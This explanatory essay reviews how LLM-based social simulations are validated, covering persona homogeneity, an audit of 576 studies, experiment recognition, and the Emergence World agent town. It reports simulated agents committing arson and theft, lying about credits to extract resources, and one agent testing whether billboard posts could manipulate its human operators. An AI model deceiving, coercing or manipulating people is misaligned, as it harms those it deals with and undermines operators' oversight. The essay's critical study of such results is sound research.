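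Language models are prone to this error. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players each pick a number and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average. GPT-4's choices, like people's, peaked at 33, 50 and 66, but it picked other numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues call the result an "average persona" and attribute it to training, which rewards a model for producing likely text and so favours what a typical person would say.

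They also reviewed 21 simulation studies that appeared at leading conferences or were widely cited. Fourteen compared their results with some kind of human benchmark, and all 14 checked averages. Only nine checked variation, and seven of those found less variation among simulated agents than among people. The sample is too small and selective to show how common this problem is across the field.

Whether low variation matters depends on the question. Wu and colleagues note that Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods appear even when the agents are much alike. But small differences between people can determine how far a riot spreads. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, each person joins once the number of people already rioting reaches that person's threshold. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person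 with threshold 1 follows, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot, though the average threshold would hardly change.

### Getting the pattern for the wrong reason

Suppose thefts occur in 10% of real groups, and two simulators both reproduce that rate with realistic variation. In the opportunity simulator, agents steal when nobody is watching the storeroom. In the debt simulator, they steal when their character description mentions money trouble. A researcher adds a lock to the storeroom in both. Thefts fall to 2% in the opportunity simulator and stay at 10% in the debt simulator. At most one of these predictions can be right, and the simulators' earlier match with real groups gives no reason to prefer either.

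*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) separates a model's ability to produce a pattern from its ability to explain how the pattern arises. It quotes an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. The sticks give good answers, but they wouldn't help predict which mistakes a tired person makes.

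Their scale has four levels, each adding to the one before. They illustrate it with an invented simulation of a social media platform.

| Level | What the researchers add | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply, and the researchers watch |
| 1 | A measurable target pattern | Opinions split into clusters, and raters find the posts believable |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, linking parts of the simulation to the real world | The feed promotes popular posts, and agents engage with posts they agree with |
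| 3 | Evidence that could support or refute the hypothesis | Survey data set the agents' starting opinions, and weakening the feed's effect reduces polarisation, as in earlier research |

A level 1 model is enough for brainstorming, and it might forecast polarisation on similar platforms. But the polarisation could come from the prompts, the network or the feed, so the model gives no basis for predicting what a new feed would do. At level 2, the researchers propose a specific cause, which they can test by removing it.

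The scale doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. Any relevant evidence is enough for level 3, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this level needs finer distinctions. A record of correct predictions can also be a reason to trust a what-if result, even without understanding the mechanism. If a simulator had correctly predicted the effects of many past locks, it would be reasonable to trust its prediction about another lock of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues accept this for situations that researchers have tested or can test, but argue that new interventions require a plausible mechanism.

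### From one agent to a whole town

Zhao and colleagues find that researchers often treat evidence that their agents work as evidence about the society. In older agent-based models, a working agent was a program without bugs, and nobody counted it as a finding. Making a language-model agent remember things and stay in character takes more effort, so much of the evidence in papers is about whether the agent does this. But Zhao and colleagues somewhat overstate the role of believability, because they treat Larooij and Törnberg's count of subjective assessments as a count of believability tests.

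A small error in each agent's behavior can become a large error across a town. Suppose each person in a real town who hears about Rosa's party tells 1.1 new people on average, while each simulated resident tells 1.3. Nobody could detect this difference by reading a conversation. But if the town is large enough, one person's news reaches about 2.6 new people in the tenth round of telling in the real town (1.1¹⁰) and 13.8 in the simulation (1.3¹⁰).

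Individual errors can also cancel out or make no difference to the outcome. Park's expectation that believable individuals will collectively behave like humans may therefore hold in some cases, but researchers have to check it by looking at the group.

### An audit of 576 simulations

These arguments show that a believable simulation can be wrong, but they don't show that existing ones are. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) provides evidence about how researchers design and check their simulations. Its September 2026 version identifies 576 studies in 350 papers, from a search of four databases for work published between December 2022 and May 2026. Language models did most of the screening. When two people screened a sample of 100 records, their decisions matched the models' on 97.

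The name comes from the initials of six principles. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each one, leaving out studies that didn't report enough to tell.

| Principle | What it requires | All studies | Open-ended societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have distinct backgrounds, personalities or roles | 85.4% | 100% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not just to figures from the researcher | 92.6% | 100% |
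| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | 83.5% | 100% |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% | 87.5% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data | 36.1% | 0% |

The audit found that 91.1% of studies violated at least one principle and only 14 studies, or 2.4%, clearly met all six. The 91.1% is high mainly because there are six tests and most studies fail three of them. If meeting one principle had no bearing on meeting another, these pass rates would leave only about 4% of studies meeting all six. A study that fails one test may still have reached the right conclusion.

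The high scores for the first three principles also need careful interpretation because the rules are lenient. A study meets the Profile principle if its agents have any one of six kinds of attribute, such as a role or a personality.

Ten studies simulated open-ended societies, the category that includes Smallville. Models could seldom identify what these studies were testing, perhaps because most had no single hypothesis. But none of the ten met the Realism principle, because the audit found no comparison with human data. The simulated societies may still have been realistic.

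Human data may be the wrong benchmark for some agent societies. For example, a researcher may study Moltbook, a network of autonomous AI agents, simply to learn how those agents behave. The audit exempts studies of machine collectives for their own sake from its principles.

### Recognising the experiment

Psychologists have long worried that people behave differently once they guess what an experiment is about. In a study of hypnosis published in 1959, Martin Orne found the expected effect only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Language models are trained on accounts of many classic experiments, so they may identify one from its prompt and produce the textbook result.

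The audit tested whether models could recognise the experiment by giving the original prompts to six leading models from 2026. Each model was told to forget its earlier instructions, work out what the user intended, consider whether the set-up replicated a social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. Other models judged the answers. On average, the six models recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases. The figure was 84% for strategic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and 25% for open-ended societies.

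A model that identifies an experiment when asked may not recognise it while playing a character, because the question itself can prompt the recognition. Many of the original simulations also ran on older models, which may have recognised less. In a pilot review of 39 papers, earlier models had an average recognition rate of 50.8%. The audit concludes that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered a different set of papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better models.

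Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, had already tried this kind of test on a well-known experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli. In that experiment, two agents each picked an option, such as the letter F or J. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents kept changing partners, and eventually the whole population settled on one option, much as people settle on a word for something.

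Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. They asked what theory it resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and said the best move was to repeat the successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that a convention that forms spontaneously would look the same from outside as one the models reproduce from published research.

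Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that knowing about the game doesn't explain what happened in it. When they asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. With a single partner, it makes sense to keep repeating a successful choice. In a population, agents that rigidly repeated their successful choices would get stuck, because different pairs start by agreeing on different options.

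The populations also did things you wouldn't expect if the models were repeating a memorised ending. Small groups of committed agents could overturn an established convention, and some populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned one without any such group. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a game and still follow its prompt literally. They admit this is hard to test conclusively.

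Their reply makes it unlikely that the agents were just following a script for the whole game, but it doesn't rule out subtler uses of training data about human behaviour. They share the concern about some other experiments. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

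A model's knowledge of published findings is a confound mainly in studies of people, because a model that repeats those findings could match the results of famous experiments and still fail to predict the result of a new one. Prior knowledge can affect people's behavior too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

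A better test would keep the incentives the same and vary only how recognisable the experiment is. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that changing the symbols would hide a game's structure, and think researchers would have to invent a new game. The audit suggests using models trained only on old texts, which couldn't have read about later experiments, but it doesn't test this.

### Prompts that ask for the result

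Steering is more direct than experiment recognition, because researchers use the prompt to tell agents how to behave. In a study of fake news, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) told their agents to "demonstrate a similar tendency" to human confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs. If the agents then hold on to their beliefs, they may only be following instructions.

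In the audit, six models were given each study's prompts and its goal, and asked whether the prompts steered agents towards that goal. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts, but they disagreed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged about 27%, while GPT-5.6 flagged 72%.

The models agreed only moderately with human coders. On 33 simulations, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For individual models it ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. The models were often stricter than the human coders and flagged personality traits that the coders considered a normal part of a character.

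The audit describes all its compliance rates as upper bounds because studies with missing information probably did worse. For steering, however, the models' strictness lowers the reported rate, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Whether an instruction counts as steering also depends on the research question. Telling most agents to be selfish would spoil a general study of cooperation, but it would suit a study of how selfish people cooperate.

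### Five experiments, run again

The audit judged most studies only by reading about them. For five, it reran the original experiment and then a version designed to follow the audit's principles. It chose these five from papers that had released complete code and violated either Minimal-Control or Unawareness, so they can't show how many of the 576 studies would give different results if rerun this way.

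| Experiment | What the audit's authors changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed the instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance | Had agents learn about relationships by talking | Balanced trios fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | Removed the instruction to be accurate | Messages lost their meaning faster |
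| Herd effect | Replaced a list of other agents' answers with a discussion | Agents were less likely to switch answers |
| Network growth | Replaced friend counts with conversations | The pattern survived |

The fake news experiment gives the clearest evidence, because its two conditions differed by only one sentence. It used 30 agents on GPT-3.5 for 20 rounds, with three runs for each of six news items. Without the sentence, the share of believers was 23.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). A repeat with reworded prompts gave a difference of 16.1 points. Agents that received the instruction repeated it in their reasoning, while those without it often wanted independent verification. The original result depended heavily on the sentence, but a third of the agents still believed the news without it.

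The social balance experiment changed much more. According to the psychologist Fritz Heider, people feel pressure to keep their relationships consistent, so the friend of a friend tends to become a friend too. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) told agents who liked whom and asked each agent whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. In the redesigned version, which also ran on Llama 3 70B, agents had personalities and talked to one another before describing their opinions in their own words. A sentiment-analysis program then labelled each opinion positive or negative.

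Part of the fall in balanced trios may therefore come from the new way of measuring opinions. If an agent described an enemy politely, for example, the program might have counted the enemy as a friend. The paper also reports tests of the changes in stages. Interaction alone made almost no difference. The reduction was 14 percentage points with the Profile principle and 26 with Unawareness. The 26 points almost equal the whole fall, so they probably include the effect of Profile. In that case, hiding the purpose of the experiment would account for about 12 points.

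There is some evidence that recognition affected the original version. Agents often cited Heider's theory when reasoning about how to treat others, so an older model could recognise this experiment unprompted. In the new version, an agent with two friends who disliked each other usually noticed the tension but stayed friends with both. The authors don't report whether agents that cited Heider produced more balanced trios than those that didn't.

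Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 15 agents play the telephone game, passing a message along in their own words. The original prompt asked them to do this "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster. The authors treat the phrase as steering, but agents should have the same instruction if the people in the human experiment they are compared with had it. The authors also found no significant difference between giving no instruction about accuracy and asking for inaccuracy (p = 0.079), but this doesn't show that the two had the same effect.

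The herd experiment, based on work by Cho and colleagues (2025), tested whether GPT-4o mini would abandon its answer to a multiple-choice question under social pressure. The odds of switching were 1.54 times as high when the prompt listed the other agents' answers as when the agent had to infer them from a conversation. If 40% switched after a conversation, about 51% would switch after seeing the list. People might also respond differently in these two cases, because reading a list and joining a discussion are different social situations.

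The network experiment came out differently. De Marzo and colleagues (2023) had agents join a network one at a time and choose friends after seeing how many friends everyone already had. A few agents ended up with a great many friends. The audit hid the friend counts, on the suspicion that they gave away the theory under test. Each newcomer instead talked to every existing member and chose up to three friends based on its impressions. This required so many conversations that the audit used 300 agents, compared with 2,500 in the original study.

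A few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest. Both networks were consistent with a power law, in which the share of agents with *k* friends is proportional to *k*<sup>−α</sup>. If α is 2, agents with 20 friends are a quarter as common as agents with 10. The estimated α was 1.90 for the original design and 2.13 for the new one. The difference of 0.23 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.84, so the networks may have been very similar or noticeably different. Still, the main pattern didn't depend on showing the friend counts, even though the original design violated three of the six principles.

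The audit's abstract says that collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under its principles, a stronger claim than most of these results support. The fake news and social balance effects shrank considerably, the herd effect weakened, and the network pattern remained. The audit compared its redesigned experiments with the originals, not with people, so it doesn't show whether 32.8% is closer than 56.1% to the share of real people who would have believed the fake news.

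## Do good stories distort what is reported from agent societies?

Claims about a simulated society can become more exaggerated with each retelling, and its designers may have built it to produce a good story. Emergence World, which the New York company Emergence AI released in May 2026, is a useful case for checking both. The company described the results in a blog post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and its researchers wrote a technical paper that includes their prompts and more detailed counts, so readers can compare the headlines with the records behind them.

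### Five worlds of ten agents

The company ran five copies of one virtual town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four of the worlds, a single language model controlled every agent: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the mixed world, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The researchers chose these lower-cost models because running ten agents for two weeks is expensive, and they note that the developers' best models might behave differently.

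Every world had the same ten characters, including Mira, a behaviour analyst, Flora, a resource strategist, and Kade, a risk researcher. They acted through more than 120 tools, which are commands the program carries out, such as walking somewhere, sending a message or publishing a blog post. Each agent lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. New laws needed the support of 70% of the agents, who could also vote to remove an agent permanently.

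Three of the tools let an agent punch another agent, steal its credits or set fire to a building. The researchers included them to create moral dilemmas and to see whether agents would use them. They told the agents in the prompt that violence was criminal and theft illegal, and described arson as an extreme criminal act in the text that came with the tool. The blog post also lists deception and hoarding among the prohibited acts, but neither the published prompt nor the town's original constitution contains a rule against them.

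The crime figures below come from the blog post.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour; 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate voting, 55–85% in favour; 12 new articles |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most voting, with approval near 55%; 15 new articles |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | A few proposals; no new articles |
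| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | No votes; no new articles |

The company ran each world several times and published one run of each, which it calls representative. The numbers varied between runs, but the researchers report that the broad outcomes did not. They make no causal claims about the models and do not claim to rank them.

The crime rate alone can't explain why the Grok world in the table was destroyed while no Gemini agents died. Ten Grok agents living for four days make at most 40 agent-days, so their 183 crimes come to at least about 4.6 per agent per day. The Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in 150 agent-days, which is also about 4.6. Under the town's rules, a punch can't kill, and an agent dies when it runs out of energy or when the others vote it out.

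The Claude world's 98% approval rate is also hard to interpret. Emergence AI describes it as a sign of rubber-stamping, but a proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its proposer in supporting it. The 58 proposals received 332 votes, an average of 5.7 each. On most proposals, at least three agents probably never voted, and some of them might have objected.

### Did peaceful agents turn coercive?

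Emergence AI reported that Claude agents that were peaceful on their own "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world. The company called this change normative drift and took it as evidence that safety depends on an agent's neighbours as well as its model. *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026), from the security company Malwarebytes, compares Claude to a well-behaved teenager who falls into bad company. *AI社会实验* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, says the Claude agents learned to steal and threaten in order to survive.

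The technical paper reports that the two Claude agents in the mixed world, Kade and Lovely, committed 3 explicit violations in 8,168 actions, or 0.04%. Kade committed all three against Flora, who ran on Gemini. By the tenth day Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice.

The company's sentence is therefore true of one agent in one dispute. It is less clear that Kade had picked up the neighbours' norms, because nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude world. Kade took 1,826 actions there without a violation. At the mixed-world rate, we would expect about 1.3 violations in that many actions, and we would see none about a quarter of the time by chance. None of the ten agents in the Claude world committed a violation, which is better evidence that surroundings matter, but it doesn't distinguish imitation from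 provocation. A follow-up could place Claude agents among neighbours who rob one another but leave the Claude agents alone. If the Claude agents still started stealing, imitation would be the better explanation.

The Grok agents changed much more, and for the better. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. This comparison is weak too, because the mixed world had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles. Still, if neighbours' norms do spread, Grok's improvement is the larger effect, and neither the blog post nor the Malwarebytes article mentions it. Reporters writing in May may not have had the figure, because a version of the project's public page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, lists the full research publication as "coming soon".

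### 352 crimes or 237?

In the Euronews article *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, Desmarais reported that the study found 352 crimes in the mixed world, the same number as in the blog post. But the breakdown by agent in the technical paper adds up to 237, about a third fewer, and Flora and Mira account for 216 of those.

The researchers don't explain the gap. It may come from intimidation, which Emergence AI includes in the crime measure on its project page but the paper's definition leaves out. However, one of Kade's three violations was a threat, so the breakdown doesn't strictly follow that definition. The gap may also come from failed attempts, which the definition excludes too. The breakdown gives Flora 28 fires, while a narrative account in the same paper gives 56, perhaps because only one of these figures includes failed attempts.

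With either total, the mixed world had fewer crimes than the Gemini world and more than the Grok world. But the larger total is almost one and a half times the smaller, so anyone quoting a total needs to say what it counts.

In both totals, a punch counts as much as burning down a library. Neither total can include lies, bribes or blackmail, because agents commit those in ordinary speech and no tool call records them.

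### Checking lies against the ledger

In a separate search for deception, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flag any that looked deceptive. Because LLM judges make mistakes, they checked every flag against the town's records, mainly the ledger of credits. In a typical confirmed case, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it a credit, while the ledger showed that it had some.

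| World | Flagged | Confirmed | Declared experiments | Not deception | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outside the Claude world, 31 of the 52 flags were wrong or impossible to check. In one case, the classifier flagged an agent's accurate complaint that a neighbour had stolen five credits and committed arson. The 11 experiments in the Claude world were open plans to spread a false claim and measure how the other agents responded. The researchers left them out of the confirmed total because it is debatable whether a declared experiment is a violation.

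The crime-free Claude world therefore had the most confirmed deception. This is as good a story as the one about bad company and needs as much care. The 29 flags came from only about six episodes, because one false plea sent to five neighbours counts five times. The Claude agents also had more time to lie. Their 18 confirmed cases in 15 days average 1.2 a day, compared with about one a day for the Grok agents before they died. Lies about credits are also the easiest kind to confirm. If all nine uncheckable flags in the mixed world were lies, that world would have 21 cases, more than the Claude world.

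None of the confirmed lies in the mixed world came from a Claude agent. The classifier flagged the Claude agents there four times, but each time they were openly offering credits for a vote. By this measure, Claude agents behaved better in the mixed world than among themselves, which is the opposite of the published story. However, two agents and a handful of episodes are too few to establish either version.

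The Grok world also looks less corrupt in the audit than in its agents' conversations. Its agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five worlds, the records show only two bought votes and no completed bribes. One of the two votes was part of a swap that involved no credits.

These counts are minimums. The classifier received at most 300 characters of detail for each action, and when a batch failed to process, the program recorded all 50 of its actions as clean.

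### What two weeks can reveal

The researchers argue for such long runs because most tests of AI agents resemble exams, with one task, a clean environment and a score within hours. Companies will leave deployed agents running for weeks among other developers' agents, which they don't control. Small differences in behaviour could build up over that time, and an agent that is safe alone could become unsafe in a group. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has raised a similar concern that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to bad outcomes for everyone.

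Emergence World gives this argument some support. The classifier's first flag in the Claude world and Kade's retaliation against Flora both came on the tenth day, so a nine-day test would have missed them.

Other results appeared much sooner. In the Grok world, the first fight broke out within hours, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction* reports the researchers as saying that the models were inclined to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, which is hard to reconcile with violations this early. The technical paper notes that the broad outcome of each world was essentially settled within a week, and suggests using the early days of a run to predict the rest. But early crime alone would not have predicted the deception in the Claude world.

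The researchers published only one run per world, so readers can't tell whether trouble in a Claude world usually starts around the tenth day or did so by chance in this run. The researchers could find out by comparing the first day, the first week and the full period across many runs.

### How the story gets in

The appeal of a good story can affect a result well before a journalist hears about it. The published prompt for Emergence World encouraged eventful behaviour. The researchers told agents that empty talk would use up their energy, that the town held many secrets, and that hugs, kisses and flirting were "more memorable than words". They told the conflict mediator to manufacture "productive conflict" and the intelligence specialist to take what it could. Every agent also had a need called influence, which it could satisfy by writing a good blog post or by asserting dominance physically.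 Punching was the first physical example listed, followed by a reminder that violence was criminal.

The idea that the designers wanted drama for its own sake is only an inference, since a test of self-restraint can reasonably include temptation. The Claude agents had the same prompt and committed no crimes, so the design can't explain why the worlds differed, but it probably raised the amount of conflict in some of them. The prompts did differ in one way that the researchers did not treat as a variable. Each one named the model the agent was running on, so a model could in principle have acted on what it had read about itself.

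The available actions shaped the stories too. Malwarebytes recounts how Mira and Flora became romantic partners, lost faith in the town's government and burned down the town hall, the pier and an office tower, after which Mira voted for its own deletion. Nobody had scripted this combination of actions, but the platform supplied a label for romantic partners, tools for flirting and arson, and a procedure for voting agents out.

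Emergence AI's blog post also reports that Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether billboard posts could manipulate them. The post presents this as an awareness that Emergence AI had not explicitly programmed. But Mira's assigned role was to run social experiments, spread strategic information and influence behaviour, so experimenting on the operators was only a small extension of its instructions.

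The company also chose which runs to publish, and it hasn't explained how it picked the "representative" ones or how many others there were. They may be the most typical runs, as the word suggests, or the liveliest, and only the unpublished runs could settle this. The public page does present the results partly as entertainment, calling them "Season 1", with a replay of each world and a second season on the way.

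The choice of episode is easier to document. The popular version combines the most dramatic episode from one world with the highest crime total from another. In *Emergence World*, the newsletter writer aigovernancelead calls Mira and Flora "the most dramatic story" and sets it in the Gemini world. Malwarebytes likewise lists self-deletion among the acts of the agents that committed 683 crimes. But all ten of the Gemini world's original agents were alive at the end, so Mira can't have been deleted there in the published run. 虎嗅网 puts the deletion in the mixed world, where Mira and Flora also ran on Gemini and seven agents died.

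Quieter episodes got less attention. On the twelfth day in the mixed world, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged tool calls, with four predictions to score later. Lovely also built a brick monument to agents who had died. The researchers were also selective in citing this as evidence that long runs can reveal constructive behaviour as well as crime.

How a writer classifies an episode matters as much as whether they include it. In the mixed world, the town hall marked a proposal to create a new agent called Lux as implemented, and the survivors wrote a letter welcoming Lux, but Lux never appeared. The researchers describe the preparations as a serious attempt to replace the dead, yet their audit counts a claim about Lux as misinformation. An agent that spoke of Lux as real might have believed the town hall's record.

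The names given to whole worlds raise a similar problem. reamby argues in *The World that deleted itself* that words such as "collapse" and "extinction" carry assumptions about what a working society looks like. The researchers defined collapse as a world in which fewer than half of the agents remain before the 15 days are up. The mixed world and the GPT-5-mini world both meet that definition, but the researchers summarise them as "complexity" and "dysfunction". Their definition of dysfunction requires an intact population, but every GPT-5-mini agent had died.

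Headlines then removed most of the caveats. Fortune's headline for *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) calls Claude "the safest", although the researchers say their study doesn't rank models. The OECD's register of AI incidents and hazards logged the experiment in an AI-generated entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026). The entry names Gemini and Grok, whose worlds had the most violence, but neither of the other two models. Six months after the release, *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) appeared with a headline that said the researchers hadn't expected what happened next. The researchers had built an arson tool to see which agents would use it, though they may not have expected these particular outcomes.

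The reasons for the wording of these headlines can only be inferred. Editors may have chosen the most gripping angle, or they may have relied on a blog post that already led with crime totals and gave Mira's deletion its own section. Emergence World is also not evidence of how often dull results go unreported, because it, like the viral Moltbook posts, did get attention. Measuring that would require listing simulations before their results were known, then counting how much coverage the uneventful ones received.

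## How can a simulation of people be tested against people?

Suppose researchers simulate a real village of 100 people, with one agent for each resident, and the village baker then holds a party. They could test the simulation in four ways, each supporting a different conclusion. They could check whether each agent made the same choice about attending as its resident, or only whether the same number of agents and residents attended. They could also check whether the simulation reproduces the results of earlier experiments with invitations, or use it to predict the result of a new one.

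| Test | What success supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Matching individuals | Predictions of how these people would answer similar questions | Whether they act as they answer, and how they behave together |
| Matching distributions | Estimates of how common an answer or action is | Which people give it, and why |
| Reproducing known experiments | The simulator can produce the effect | Whether the model had already read the result |
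| Predicting new experiments | Forecasts for similar experiments | What happens in cases unlike those in the test |

A simulator that predicts individuals well can still predict the group badly. If each villager has a 30% chance of coming to a party, the best guess about any one of them is that they will stay at home. A simulator that always guesses this will be right for about 70% of villagers, but it will predict that nobody comes, when about 30% will.

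### Interviews with 1,000 people

After Smallville, Park's team turned to simulating real people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults. The study first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and in November 2026 the team published a new version under the present title, with new simulations on Claude Opus 5.5. It worked like this:

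1. Each participant talked for two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a set script and added its own follow-up questions.
2. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, and a 44-item personality test. They also played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments.
3. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.
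4. For each participant, the researchers gave the model one kind of information, such as the interview transcript or a list of demographic facts, and had it answer the same questions.

When the researchers gave the model a participant's survey answers, they removed the one it had to predict, and for personality they removed every item about the same trait. An interview can also reveal an answer if one of its questions is nearly the same as a survey question, so the researchers compared 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar.

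### Allowing for people's own inconsistency

People don't always give the same answer twice. After two weeks, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers to the General Social Survey. It would be unfair to mark an agent down for failing to match answers that the person wouldn't have repeated, so the 2024 version of the study divided one rate by the other:

*normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy / person's own consistency*

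If an agent matches 60% of the answers of somebody who repeats 80% of them, its normalised accuracy is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of saying yes each time they answer a yes-or-no question. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An agent that always says yes will match 90% of their answers, so its normalised accuracy will be about 1.1 (0.9 / 0.82).

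The measure also needs a baseline. Suppose 70% of people give the most popular answer to each question, and people repeat 80% of their answers. A program that uses no information about individuals and always gives the most popular answer will then have a normalised accuracy of 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, which is higher than that of the agent that scored 0.75.

These are the results for the General Social Survey in the 2026 version. The last column divides each accuracy by 79.5%.

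| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| The participant's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Extra training on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 |

Even agents given only demographic facts score 0.76, so a score in the 0.80s is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the demographic agents' score and the participants' own consistency the extra information closed. The interview closed 47% of it, and the interview and survey answers together closed 65%, which is a substantial gain. The last row comes from a smaller open-weight model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the test questions, so this method works only for questions that many real people have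 already answered.

The 2024 version reported a normalised accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* compares this with roughly 70% for agents given only demographic facts, and points out that matching recorded answers doesn't show that an agent could pass for the person in conversation.

Interviews and surveys also helped the model predict participants' personalities, but not what they did in the economic games. The simulated players remained more rational than the real ones. This failure is important for simulating behaviour because the games were the part of the study in which participants' choices cost them money.

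Four of the authors have since founded companies that simulate people, and a fifth holds shares in one. They collected the data and did the first analyses before then, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Digital twins and new questions

A digital twin is an agent meant to stand in for one real person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) criticised the 2024 version of the 1,000-person study because outsiders could not get the data or tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The 2026 version partly answers this criticism. It describes the check for overlapping questions, and academic researchers can now apply for the survey answers, though not the interviews.

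Peng and colleagues also worried that both this study and their own earlier one relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which the models' training data might have covered. In their earlier study, twins had reached a normalised accuracy of 88%. For a harder test, the team ran 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 of the same people, measuring 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, and each prompt contained the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

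Most of the new questions had numerical answers, so the researchers measured accuracy by distance:

*accuracy = 1 − (average difference between twin and person / range of the scale)*

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's.

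| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 points higher than the 63% that random answers get. The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than the demographic facts did, but they improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people of similar background rate themselves 2 and 4. Agents with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but the full twins put the two people in the right order.

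The size of a correlation also depends on how a study calculates it. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people, one question at a time. The 1,000-person study calculated them across questions within each person, which usually gives higher numbers. If nearly everyone likes holidays more than taxes, an agent that predicts this will do well for every participant, even if it gives the same answers for all of them.

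The weak correlation partly reflects how hard the answers are to predict. The team also trained a standard machine-learning program on real people's answers to each new question. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its correlation with the remaining participants stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as this program did when trained on roughly 180 people, and they needed no answers to the new question. That could be useful to a researcher who only wants to know who is more likely to agree with something.

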